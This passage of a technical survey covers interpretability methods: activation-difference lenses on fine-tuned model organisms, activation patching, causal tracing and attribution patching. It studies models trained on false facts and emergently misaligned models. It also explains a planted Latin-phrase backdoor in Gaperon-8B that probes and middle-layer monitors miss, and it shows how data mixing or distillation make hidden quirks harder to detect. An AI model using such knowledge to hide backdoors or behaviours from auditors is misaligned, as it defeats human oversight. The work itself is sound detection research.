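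The result depends on the prompt and on the scale of $\bar\delta_j$. The example words in the prompt can show up in the answer, so the researchers used three versions of the prompt and kept only tokens that ranked fairly high in all three. They also rescaled $\bar\delta_j$ to the length of a typical activation, tried 30 multipliers between 0.5 and 200, and had another language model choose the one that gave the largest set of related words. Selecting for coherent lists could produce a theme where there is none, so they also applied the procedure to the average activations of each model by itself. Far fewer of the resulting tokens were related to the fine-tuning.

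In the last step, steering, the researchers added $\alpha\bar\delta_j$ to every token position of the fine-tuned model while it answered 20 everyday prompts, with $\alpha$ set close to the largest value that kept the text coherent. This pushes the model further in the direction fine-tuning has already moved it. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training on sequences of numbers. When steered and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began to write about "a cozy cat coffee". The Patchscope also put "cat", "tiger" and "kitty" among the ten most likely tokens for this model. None of these words appeared in the model's training data, so the Patchscope can reveal a trait that a person reading the data would miss.

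*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* interprets the difference another way, by passing $\bar\delta$ through the Jacobian lens. *Diff Mining* compares the two models' logits on unrelated text and also finds tokens that point to the fine-tuning. This fits a test by Minder and colleagues on two small models, in which the tokens became more relevant towards the last layer, although steering worked best from the middle layer.

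### Results on 33 model organisms

Minder and colleagues tested the lens on 33 model organisms built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six showed emergent misalignment, six gave hints about a secret word, and one was the cat model. At the most informative position, between 20 and 80 per cent of the top 20 Patchscope tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning, depending on the kind of organism and the model.

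The researchers gave the tokens, along with steered and unsteered answers, to an AI agent based on GPT-5 so that they wouldn't have to rely on their own reading. The agent could also query the models, but each prompt had to go to both. A second model, given the facts about the training, graded the agent's description of it from 1 to 5. Other agents received only ordinary answers and were allowed more queries.

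| What the agent had | Queries | Broad objective (grade 2 or more) | Specific detail (grade 4 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lens readings | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Lens readings | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| No internal access | 50 | 39% | 1% |

A grade of 2 is easy to get. For documents about why one company's productivity rose, "business strategy" would be enough. For a false-fact model, a 4 requires the agent to state at least a tenth of the key facts exactly, or about a quarter of them in general terms. So agents could usually identify the subject of the training from the readings, but much less often what the model had learned about it. The agents without internal access did very well on the secret-word models, whose replies make it obvious that they are playing a guessing game, so these agents' disadvantage on the other model organisms was larger than their average disadvantage.

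The choice of agent made little difference to this pattern. In a single run, an agent built on a weaker model that doesn't reason before answering found the broad objective for 97 per cent of organisms when given the readings and five queries, and for 12 per cent when given 50 queries but no readings.

An agent given a list of tokens still has to guess how they fit together. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses a model trained to describe activations in sentences. The model's descriptions of the difference included the secret word for most of the secret-word models. The method did worse than the Activation Difference Lens on emergent misalignment, possibly because the descriptions focused on the format of the text.

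### Why unrelated text carries a trace

The fine-tuned model represents cake even while reading the first words of a random web page. Minder and colleagues think this is a form of overfitting. All 40,000 training documents are about baking, so a model that always represents baking will predict them better. Nothing in the training data penalises it for doing this on other subjects.

They tested the idea by undoing the change along $\bar\delta$ alone. At every token, they replaced the fine-tuned model's value along this direction with the base model's value. With $\hat d$ as $\bar\delta$ scaled to length 1,

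$$\tilde h = h^{\text{fine-tuned}} + \left(\hat d \cdot h^{\text{base}} - \hat d \cdot h^{\text{fine-tuned}}\right)\hat d.$$

If $\hat d = (1, 0)$, the base activation is $(1, 2)$ and the fine-tuned activation is $(4, 3)$, the result is $(1, 3)$. The first number returns to its base value, and the second keeps its fine-tuned value.

If the explanation is right, this edit should raise the loss (the error in predicting the next token) on the fine-tuning documents and lower it on ordinary text. The researchers tested three models, from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 families, and the loss on the fine-tuning documents rose in all three. On ordinary text, the loss fell for Qwen and Llama but rose slightly for Gemma, by about as much as with control directions. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning had moved Gemma's activations so far that pasting in base-model values along any direction did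 some damage.

For control directions, the researchers used differences between pairs of activations from the base model, which probably lie in directions that the model uses. Random vectors would be too easy a comparison, because later layers may hardly use them. Replacing values along the control directions had close to no effect in the other models.

*The Illusion of Expertise* (2026) describes a similar test for models that take both images and text. The researchers estimate the constant part of the difference from blank, shuffled or random images, which have no coherent content. They then subtract a multiple of it while the fine-tuned model generates text. As controls, they subtract either a random direction of the same size or the average trace from models fine-tuned on other subjects. The second control can separate the effect of one particular subject from the effect of narrow fine-tuning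 in general.

### Mixing in unrelated data

If overfitting to a single subject causes the trace, then a more varied training set should weaken it. Minder and colleagues kept the 40,000 false-fact documents and added up to 80,000 samples of ordinary web text. Even 4,000 extra samples reduced the trace considerably. With equal amounts of web text and false-fact documents, the agent's average grade no longer rose above 2 in any setting. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces*, an earlier post about the same research, suggests that including unrelated text from the start helps because always representing the one subject is then no longer the best solution, and even the first training updates push the model towards it much less.

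Sometimes the trained belief weakened too. The researchers measured the belief with multiple-choice questions, open questions, and a choice between a true and a false account of the facts. In the small Llama model, 4,000 extra samples were enough to reduce the trace to the level of the controls, but they also weakened the false belief. This trade-off was much milder in Qwen and Gemma. Training on fewer documents also tended to weaken both the trace and the belief.

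In the emergent misalignment experiments, the researchers mixed ordinary chat data into the bad-advice training data. The trace became weaker, though it still helped the agent do better than it did without internal access. The models stayed misaligned, with only small reductions for some kinds of advice. This suggests that much of the trace is a by-product of narrow training and that the behaviour doesn't depend on it. An investigator who reads "stocks" and "investments" from $\bar\delta$ learns the topic of the training data but still has to find the part of the model that produces the bad advice.

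Removing the trace directly was less successful. The researchers repeated the false-fact training while ablating the five $\bar\delta$ directions at the middle layer, but a substantial trace still formed, and only one of the three models became harder for the agent to interpret.

### Ordinary chat training

Chat training uses examples on many subjects. When Minder and colleagues compared three base models with their chat versions, they found little or no trace of the training data. The exception was a position in Qwen3 1.7B where seven Chinese phrases, such as "under the condition", counted as relevant, though it is unclear whether they mean anything. The researchers lacked the original training data and used a public chat dataset instead, so they could have missed a trace specific to the original data.

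They also tried image-and-text models that other researchers had fine-tuned for biomedicine, food and satellite imagery. The fine-tuning data was more varied than the false-fact documents, and the traces were weak but sometimes still readable.

The effects of narrow training can even obscure those of chat training. For ten model organisms trained on false facts, the researchers subtracted the activations of the original base model instead of those of the chat model that the false-fact training had started from. The difference then also included the effects of chat training, but the agent's grades did not change significantly. This helps investigators who have only an older checkpoint. It also suggests that the false-fact training changed the activations far more than a realistic change to a model would.

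Model organisms may therefore be a poor test of interpretability methods. A method that finds a hidden behaviour in a narrowly fine-tuned model may only be detecting that the training data was repetitive, and could fail on a behaviour a model picked up during ordinary training. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* raises the separate concern that deliberately training a model to behave badly can make it less coherent or less capable in unrelated ways.

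### The Model Organism Lottery

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the training method matters by training the same behaviour into a model in several ways and comparing how readable the results were. They did this with three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking, a preference for Italian food, and a fixation on submarines when the subject is military. The current version of the study covers 61 model organisms with about 1 billion parameters each (the first version had 54), plus another 96 trained on their outputs.

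Six of the seven training methods add a separate stage of fine-tuning at the end, using demonstrations of the quirk, documents that describe it, or pairs of answers from which the model learns to prefer the quirky one. Each kind of data is used either alone or mixed with an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh method, integrated training, mixes quirky pairs with the ordinary ones in the model's original preference training. According to a post about *The Model Organism Lottery*, the quirky pairs made up less than 2.5 per cent of that dataset.

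A quirk is probably easier to detect in the activations of a model that shows it more often, which would make the comparison unfair. The researchers therefore adjusted the training until all the variants with a given quirk showed it about equally often. They then looked for the quirk with the logit lens, the Jacobian lens, steering, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations.

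Even when the behaviour was equally strong, the variants differed widely in how easy they were to read. For almost every quirk, the integrated variants were the hardest or second hardest to read with activation oracles and steering, although the logit lens gave one counterexample. This supports the suspicion that a separate stage of narrow fine-tuning makes a quirk unrealistically easy to find.

The study does not support mixing as a reliable remedy. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, mixing made the quirk clearly harder to read in two cases, made it clearly easier in two, and made almost no difference in four. This may differ from Minder and colleagues' result because Szablewski and colleagues kept the strength of the behaviour fixed, whereas in the earlier experiment the false belief sometimes weakened along with the trace. That can't be the whole explanation, because the belief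 weakened much less in Qwen and Gemma. The two studies also used different quirks and tools.

Training a second "student" model, built on a different base, on the first model's outputs also made the quirk hard to read, and took fewer resources. Activation oracles identified the quirk 16.3 per cent of the time in the students, compared with 41.1 per cent in the models trained directly. The researchers suggest that the original training data has an unnatural style that leaves its own mark on a model. The student doesn't inherit that mark because it learns from answers in which the quirk appears amid the first model's ordinary writing.

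The submarine quirk was also harder to read when the training data was synthetic, and changing the base model sometimes changed which training method gave the most readable result. Shuffling the order of the training data made little difference, so chance variation between runs probably doesn't explain the results. But the models were small and the quirks were benign, and nobody has repeated the comparison with a behaviour like deception in a large model.

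A high score on one model organism is therefore weak evidence of how a method will do on another, let alone on a released model. The study's best results also generally came from comparing the organism with a reference model that lacked the quirk. Without a reference model, the tools often performed poorly.

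## Activation patching: finding which internal states carry a behaviour

Activation patching needs only one model because it copies activations between that model's runs on two contrasting prompts. Repeating the copy for every layer, token position or attention head shows where the model carries the difference between the prompts.

### Choosing a pair of prompts

Patching finds different parts of the model depending on how the two prompts differ. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". If the other prompt is "The Louvre is in", patching finds the parts that deal with the landmark. If it is the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro", the landmark stays the same and patching finds the parts that represent the language. Comparing "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "The Colosseum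 is in the country of" finds the parts that determine which fact about the Colosseum the model recalls.

The prompts should also line up token by token, because patching copies a vector from one position to the same position in the other run. Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026) made sure of this in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, which studies what happens inside a model when a comment or function name contradicts the code. They wrote 45 short Python snippets, each with one version that changes the description, for example from "even" to "odd", and another that changes the code, for example from 0 to 1. Every change keeps the token count the same in all four models they tested. When the models predicted a snippet's output, the states that mattered were at the changed words in early layers, at a few later tokens in middle layers, and at the end of the prompt in late layers.

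Much of the early work used sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right next word is "Mary", the indirect object. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes "John" the right answer. Changing all three names to unrelated ones leaves no right answer, because no name is repeated. Researchers still use the task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it partly because the answer is a single token, which makes success easy to score.

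### Turning the behaviour into a number

The three usual metrics are the probability of the right answer, the logit difference and the KL divergence. For the sentence about John and Mary, the logit difference is

$$\mathrm{LD} = \mathrm{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \mathrm{logit}(\text{John}).$$

The KL divergence compares the model's whole output distribution $P$ with the distribution $P_{\text{clean}}$ that it gives on the original prompt, over all tokens $t$:

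$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{clean}} \,\|\, P) = \sum_t P_{\text{clean}}(t)\,\log\frac{P_{\text{clean}}(t)}{P(t)}.$$

Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference for most purposes. The logits are close to a linear function of the residual stream, so a component that adds 1 to the logit difference adds roughly that much whatever the other components add. Its effect on the probability, however, depends heavily on the starting probability. Raising a token's logit by 2 takes its probability from 50 to 88 per cent, but from 0.1 to only 0.7 per cent. Another advantage is that a component that raises the logits of names in general doesn't affect the logit difference, because it raises "Mary" and "John" equally.

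The choice of metric can determine whether researchers find a component. GPT-2 small has two attention heads that make the model less likely to predict the correct name. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, looked for them by replacing the second "John" with "Mary" and restoring one head at a time. They counted a head as found if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. They found both heads using the logit difference, but only one using probability. The altered prompt had already reduced the probability of "Mary" to about 3 per cent, so restoring a head could lower it by at most about 3 percentage points, and a head had to change it by 2.7 points to count. When they replaced all three names, the probability fell to 0.05 per cent and they found neither head using this metric.

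The logit difference can suggest a recovery when a patch has only damaged the model. On the altered prompt, the model strongly favours the wrong answer, so a patch that flattens its predictions will lower that answer's logit. Checking the two logits separately reveals this. KL divergence covers the full output, so it also registers changes unrelated to the task. Accuracy is worse for exploring because a component can contribute a great deal without changing the top answer. Metrics take very little compute compared with running the model, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise using several.

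### Three runs and a recovery score

The standard procedure has three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the original prompt, and researchers save its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, it reads the altered prompt, and they record the metric.
3. In the patched run, it reads the altered prompt again, but they overwrite one activation with its saved value from the clean run. The model computes everything after that point as usual.

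With $m$ as the metric, the score for the patched activation is

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

Suppose the logit difference is 4.0 in the clean run, −2.0 in the corrupted run, and 2.5 after restoring one layer's attention output at the last token. The recovery is then

$$\frac{2.5 - (-2.0)}{4.0 - (-2.0)} = \frac{4.5}{6} = 75\%.$$

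The scores for different activations need not add up to 100 per cent. If a signal passes through the residual stream at ten successive layers, restoring the stream at any one of them may recover nearly all of the behaviour. An individual score can also be negative or exceed 100 per cent.

### Restoring a behaviour and breaking it

Copying clean activations into a corrupted run is called denoising, and it tests whether the patched activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Researchers can also test whether an activation is necessary by copying its corrupted version into the clean run, which is called noising. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score answers, uses noising by default and takes its prompt pairs from answers that people preferred or rejected.

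Denoising and noising can identify different components in the same model. Suppose component C produces the right answer only if both A and B send it the right signal. Denoising finds only C, because restoring A or B alone leaves the other corrupted. Noising finds all three, because corrupting any of them breaks the behaviour. If either signal is enough for C, the results are reversed. Noising finds only C, because corrupting A or B alone leaves the other working, and denoising finds all three, because restoring any of them restores the behaviour.

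Heimersheim and Nanda use an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" to show that restoring one component can be sufficient to recover a behaviour even when that component normally depends on others. An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer detects the combination and raises the logit for "Prize". Restoring the neuron's clean activation in a run on two random words brings "Prize" back, because that activation was computed in the clean run, where the head had already copied "Nobel". Denoising can therefore find a place where the information has been combined and miss the components that brought it there.

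### Causal tracing of factual recall

Meng, Bau and colleagues made patching widely known with *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), in which they called their version causal tracing. They wanted to find where a model recalls a fact, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle. They tested GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, on 1,000 statements that it already completed correctly.

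For the corrupted run, they kept the same prompt and added random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, here "The Space Needle". The noise had three times the standard deviation of ordinary token embeddings. It reduced the average probability of the right answer from 27.0 to 8.5 per cent, a total effect of 18.6 percentage points before rounding. They then restored the residual stream at one token and one layer, and measured how much of the probability came back.

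Restoring states had large effects in two places. One was the last token of the prompt in the last layers, which is unsurprising because the model makes its prediction there. The other was the last token of the subject in the middle layers, where restoring a single state at layer 15 raised the probability by 8.7 percentage points on average, nearly half of the total effect.

The researchers next restored only what the MLP layers or the attention layers had added. Restoring one layer at a time had very little effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers together. At the last subject token, restoring the MLP contributions recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

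In a further test, Meng and colleagues restored an early state but froze the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, but states in higher layers kept most of it. This suggests that the middle MLP layers process the subject's name in a way that later layers need. They proposed that these MLP layers recall facts about the subject and that attention in later layers copies the result to the end of the prompt.

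Some facts don't fit the average pattern. When the model recalled who makes Windows Media Player, the important token was "Windows" rather than the last word of the name. In larger models, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, the pattern was similar, but attention in the first few layers mattered more. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) reports the same for GPT-J on 501 facts. Meng and colleagues also changed facts by editing the MLP weights they had located, but whether tracing finds the best place to edit is a separate question.

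### Path patching and the indirect-object circuit

Causal tracing found a region of the model. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to explain a whole behaviour in terms of individual attention heads. They studied how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads each, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, the model favoured the right name over the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

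Ordinary patching mixes a head's direct effect on the answer with its indirect effects through later heads. The researchers introduced path patching to separate them. To measure how head A directly affects a later head B, they:

1. ran the model on the original sentence and on one with three unrelated names, and saved the activations from both;
2. ran the original sentence again with A's output from the other sentence, while holding all other heads at their original outputs, and recorded what B then received;
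3. ran the original sentence once more, giving B that changed input and letting everything after B respond normally.

The drop in the logit difference measures how much the model relies on the path from A to B. Using the logits as the endpoint instead of B gives A's direct effect on the answer.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the answer. Three heads in layers 9 and 10, which they called name movers, had large direct effects in favour of "Mary". These heads gave "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.59, and tests on the heads' weights showed that they copy whichever name they attend to. Two other heads, which Zhang and Nanda later tried to detect, instead lowered the logit of the name they attended to.

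The researchers then investigated why the name movers attend to "Mary". They used path patching on the name movers' queries, the vectors that determine where a head attends, and traced the effect to four heads in layers 7 and 8. When they patched these heads, the name movers attended more to "John". The researchers called the four S-inhibition heads because they suppress attention to the subject. The S-inhibition heads depend on earlier heads that detect, at the second "John", that the name has already appeared. These earlier heads mainly pass on the position of the first "John". Patching in a different position reduced the logit difference almost as much as patching the S-inhibition heads, while patching in a different name at the same position hardly changed it.

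The full circuit has 26 heads of seven kinds. It finds the names, rules out the repeated one and copies the other. When the researchers replaced all other heads with their average activations, the circuit kept 87 per cent of the logit difference. They also used the circuit to predict that, if the model relies on detecting a repeated name, mentioning Mary again should lead it to make mistakes. After they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model ranked "John" above "Mary" 23 per cent of the time, compared with 0.4 per cent when the added sentence was about John. They admit that someone could have thought of this example without knowing the circuit.

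The circuit is also incomplete. When the researchers ablated all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent because other heads took over, a form of self-repair. They then removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model to check whether the two still behaved alike. The two behaved alike when the heads were chosen at random, but a deliberate search found sets of heads whose removal left the logit differences as much as 3.09 apart. The researchers also did not examine the MLP layers, although the model failed at the task when they ablated every MLP layer after the first.

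### How the corruption and the unit of patching change the map

Zhang and Nanda repeated parts of both experiments with different settings. For the indirect-object task they restored the output of one head at a time, without path patching, and counted how many of the known heads they found:

| Words replaced | Metric | Name movers | S-inhibition heads | Heads against the right name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
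| Second "John", by "Mary" | Logit difference | 1 of 3 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Second "John", by "Mary" | Probability | 1 of 3 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 2 |
| First "John" and "Mary", by random names | Logit difference | 3 of 3 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| First "John" and "Mary", by random names | Probability | 1 of 3 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |

An investigator who tried only one pair of prompts would have missed a whole class of heads. Changing the two names while keeping their positions reveals the heads that process the names, but not the S-inhibition heads, probably because those mostly deal with positions.

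Random noise gives yet another set of maps. It puts the model into states it never enters on real text, and Zhang and Nanda found signs that this disrupts the mechanism under study. On normal sentences, the name movers gave "Mary" an attention weight of 0.58. Swapping the second name turned their attention to "John", while noise at that position split their attention, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the S-inhibition heads recovered only 49 per cent of the logit difference after noise, compared with 104 per cent after the name swap.

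For factual recall, Zhang and Nanda built 145 pairs of prompts, such as one about the Eiffel Tower and one about the Colosseum, and patched the MLP layers of GPT-2 XL at the last subject token. The effect of patching peaked clearly around layer 16 when they corrupted the prompt with noise, but the peak nearly vanished when they swapped the subject instead. Across settings, the peak was two to five times higher with noise. On addition and subtraction in GPT-J, however, swapped prompts gave the sharper peak, so noise does not always exaggerate localisation. On a third task, completing a range of years with a later year, the two methods identified mostly different heads. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapped prompts where possible because they keep the model on ordinary text.

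Results also depend on how many layers are patched at once. Meng and colleagues restored ten MLP layers together. Zhang and Nanda compared this approach with restoring each layer separately and adding up the effects. When they corrupted the input with noise and measured probability, as in the original experiment, restoring the layers together gave a peak 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the summed effects, depending on the number of layers. The peak for single layers was fairly weak. Several layers may together do something that none does alone, or restoring them all may stop corrupted information from re-entering between them. Causal tracing therefore supports the claim that a range of middle MLP layers matters for factual recall, but provides little evidence about any individual layer in that range.

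Heimersheim and Nanda advise patching the residual stream first, then heads and MLP layers, and finally the paths between them. A coarse patch is more likely to detect a mechanism spread over many components, and finer patches can then separate it into parts.

### How a Latin phrase switches a model to French

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) applied this sequence to a backdoor in Gaperon-8B, an open 32-layer model whose developers had planted a harmless trigger in its pretraining data. When a particular three-word Latin phrase (nine tokens) follows an English text, the model continues in French.

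Their metric was the average logit of a set of French words minus that of a set of English words. Its median was 5.5 with the trigger and −0.7 without it. With the nine tokens in random order, the median was −0.5, so the model responds to the phrase, not just to its tokens. The order of the three words mattered much less. Only complete reversal lowered the success rate much, from 99 to 70 per cent. For the corrupted run, the researchers replaced the embeddings of the trigger tokens with noise. They used 100 prompts and five noise samples for each.

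#### Early layers: gathering the trigger

They first restored the residual stream at the last position, which holds the final trigger token and is where the model predicts the next word. At layer 3 this recovered 1 per cent of the effect. Recovery rose steeply over the next few layers and was nearly complete soon after layer 7. Restoring all nine trigger positions recovered about 100 per cent from the first layer. The information must therefore start spread over the nine tokens and reach the last one mostly in layers 3 to 7.

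Attention heads must carry it there, since only attention moves information between positions. But none of the 128 heads in layers 3 to 6 recovered more than about 3 per cent of the effect, and the ten strongest together accounted for 20 to 25 per cent. In the indirect-object task, by contrast, three name movers stood out immediately. An investigator who started by patching single heads might have concluded that there was nothing to find.

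#### Middle layers: a signal that doesn't look French

The researchers also trained probes, simple classifiers that use the residual stream at a given layer to classify the text as French or English. The probes identified ordinary French correctly at every layer. On triggered prompts, they mostly classified the text as English from the middle layers until just before the end, even though patching showed that the last position already carried what the model needed to switch to French.

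Kulumba and colleagues conclude that the trigger signal travels at right angles to the model's normal representation of French. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the probes couldn't detect the signal. When they calculated the direction from English to French using 30 pairs of sentences, the pairs agreed only in layers 0 to 5, so the layers where the signal seemed most hidden had no consistent French direction for it to be at right angles to. Either way, a monitor that looked for signs of French in the middle layers would have missed the backdoor.

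No MLP layer between 5 and 30 had a positive recovery score, and most scores were between −5 and −20 per cent. The researchers attribute the negative scores to inserting one clean output among corrupted ones, and do not take them as evidence that these layers suppress French.

#### The last layer: turning the signal into French

Restoring only the final layer's MLP output recovered 62 per cent of the effect. The attention in layer 17 made the next largest contribution, 22 per cent, but this varied greatly between prompts. Removing that layer's attention output did not reliably remove the French, so its role is unclear.

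The researchers then patched in the other direction, replacing the state at the last position of a triggered run with its corrupted version, one layer at a time. Patching any single layer eliminated the switch to French. This result is almost guaranteed for the final layers, because the model computes its prediction from that position. It is more informative for the middle layers, where the earlier trigger tokens were still intact and later attention heads could have read them again. The edit can make the model's output incoherent, so it is not yet a usable defence.

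#### Repeating the experiment without noise

In six of ten test cases, the noise had made the model produce output such as repeated characters and fragments of code instead of English. Kulumba and colleagues therefore repeated the main measurements on 30 prompts, replacing the trigger tokens with common words such as "the" and "of" instead of adding noise. The recovery scores from the two methods were within about 3 percentage points of each other at layers 7, 15 and 31, and for the last MLP layer.

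At layer 3, recovery was 47 per cent with common words and 1 per cent with noise. Restoring the last position at layer 3 helps little if heads in the following layers receive pure noise from the other trigger tokens. The researchers say the overall structure persists after the change, and in the later layers it clearly does. But with common words, the midpoint is at about layer 3, earlier than layers 4 to 5 in the first map.

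The result comes from one trigger in one model. Gaperon-8B has a second trigger, for German, but the patching results for that trigger were too noisy to interpret. The researchers think this is because the model saw very little German in training.

### Estimating many patches at once

It is easy to patch each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small, which takes 144 patched runs for each pair of prompts. Patching every small component of a large model takes too much compute. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) calculate in *AtP* that Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, has 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, each of which would need its own run.

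Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate. The gradient of the metric with respect to an activation gives the rate at which the metric changes as each entry of the activation changes. If that rate stayed constant all the way from the corrupted to the clean value, the effect of restoring the activation would be

$$\hat\Delta = (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}}) \cdot \nabla_a m,$$

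with the gradient taken in the corrupted run. For example, let the clean activation be $(3, 1)$, the corrupted one $(1, 2)$ and the gradient $(0.5, 0.2)$. The difference is $(2, -1)$ and the estimate is $1.0 - 0.2 = 0.8$. For noising, one takes the gradient in the clean run and reverses the difference.

A single backward pass, the calculation used in training, gives the gradients for every activation in the model, so two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effects of all 2.7 billion patches. Kramár and colleagues recommend ranking all components by estimated effect, then actually patching the top ones to remove false positives.

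#### Where the estimate fails

The estimate is poor when the rate of change is not constant, and attention often causes this. When a patch changes the score of just one token, that token's attention weight is a sigmoid function of the score, which is nearly flat at both ends. Suppose the score is 10 in the run where researchers take the gradient and −10 in the other. The actual weight changes from almost 1 to almost 0. But the slope at 10 is about 0.000045, so the estimated change is $-20 \times 0.000045 \approx -0.0009$, and an important head seems irrelevant. Kramár and colleagues correct for this by recalculating the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the steps after that. This takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

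The second problem is that a component's direct and indirect effects can nearly cancel, so a small error in either can badly distort the estimated total. Suppose a component has a direct effect of 2.0 on the metric and an indirect effect of −1.8 through later layers, for a total of 0.2. If the estimate overstates the indirect effect by 10 per cent, the total comes out as 0.02, a tenth of the true value. To reduce this risk, researchers block the gradient through one layer at a time, repeat the estimate, and average the absolute values of the results. This takes one backward pass per layer.

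Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, looked for a more general way to tell which estimates to trust. They add the next term of the Taylor expansion. With $\delta$ as the change in the activation and $H$ as the matrix of second derivatives of the metric,

$$\Delta \approx \nabla_a m \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^T H \delta.$$

If the second term is small compared with the first, the simple estimate is probably sound. The ratio of the second term's size to the first's serves as a reliability score, and a value near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. Calculating the second term for a component takes about three times as long as an ordinary backward pass, so they suggest correcting only the components whose scores are high.

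They found that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to the patch. For MLP neurons, the curvature of the neuron's own activation function was almost uncorrelated with the curvature of the metric, and using it to correct the estimates made them much worse.

In the sigmoid example, the first term is about −0.0009 and the second about −0.009, so the reliability score is 10, which is a clear warning. But even the corrected estimate is only −0.01, while the true change is −1. For large changes, Zhang and Wang divide the path between the two activations into steps and recalculate both terms at each one. Five steps give an estimate of −0.86. On Llama 3.1 8B, a five-step version reduced the error of attribution patching by up to 82 per cent.

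Researchers can remove false positives by checking the highest-ranked components with exact patches, but this won't reveal an important component whose estimated effect is near zero. To look for such components, Kramár and colleagues patch random groups of the remaining components exactly. If even large groups have little effect, the researchers can put a statistical limit on how much any missed component is likely to matter.

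## From influential activations to the weights that produce them

Suppose researchers run a patching experiment on "The Colosseum is in" and find an attention head whose output restores the answer "Rome". The head may only be copying that answer, while the weights that connect the Colosseum with Rome are in some earlier layer. The same head might copy "Paris" in a sentence about the Louvre. Activation patching can't show whether the head's own weights store the association, because the saved activation already contains whatever the earlier layers computed. This matters to anyone who wants to change the behaviour permanently, since that means changing weights.

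### Does tracing a fact show where to edit it?

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose which MLP layers to edit when changing a fact. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether this works for individual facts, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completes correctly. For each fact and layer, they traced the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers together and measured what fraction of the lost probability this restored.

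They then made the model state a falsehood, for example that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden. Their main tool was ROME, the editing method of Meng and colleagues, which makes a rank-one change to the output matrix of a single MLP layer. They tried it at nine different layers and scored each edit by how far it raised the probability of the false answer:

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}.$$

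An edit that takes the false answer from 1 to 95 per cent scores $0.94/0.99 \approx 0.95$.

Tracing effects barely predicted edit scores. If a fact is easiest to change where the model stores it, edits should score higher at layers with large tracing effects. But the correlation between tracing effect and edit score was −0.13 at layer 6, which ROME uses by default in GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers. The edited layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 per cent.

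Those two percentages probably make tracing look worse than it is. ROME's average score was above 96 per cent at every layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across all the combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variance on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most with fine-tuning on a task designed to resemble it, in which the edited model has to give the true answer despite noise in the subject's embeddings. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

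Their explanation is that information builds up gradually in the residual stream, so an edit at one layer can override what several others contribute. Tracing shows where the model carries a fact during a run, which may not be the best place to edit the weights. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the edited weights held the original fact, although many earlier studies used edits to confirm their localisations.

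The experiments covered two fairly small models and simple one-sentence facts. Tracing was more useful for choosing a token position than for choosing a layer. It pointed to the last token of the subject, and ROME works better on average when it targets that token.

### Weight patching

Editing new information into a model doesn't reveal which weights held the old information. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for the weights behind a capability by copying weights between two models with the same architecture, one of which has the capability while the other lacks it or shows it only weakly. They studied the ability to follow instructions that a program can check, such as answering in capital letters, using the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama models with 3, 8 and 13 billion parameters.

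No single output token shows whether a model is following such an instruction, so they first needed an internal measure. The procedure is:

1. Run the tuned model on prompts with the instruction and on the same prompts without it. Average the difference in the residual stream at one token position to get a vector for each layer.
2. Add each vector to the base model's activations in turn, and keep the one that best makes it obey. This vector is $v$, and its layer is the anchor layer.
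3. Copy the weights of one component from the tuned model into the base model. For an attention head, these are its query and output matrices. For a neuron, they are all the weights into and out of it.
4. Run the patched model on a prompt that contains the instruction, and measure how much closer its activation at the anchor layer has moved to $v$.

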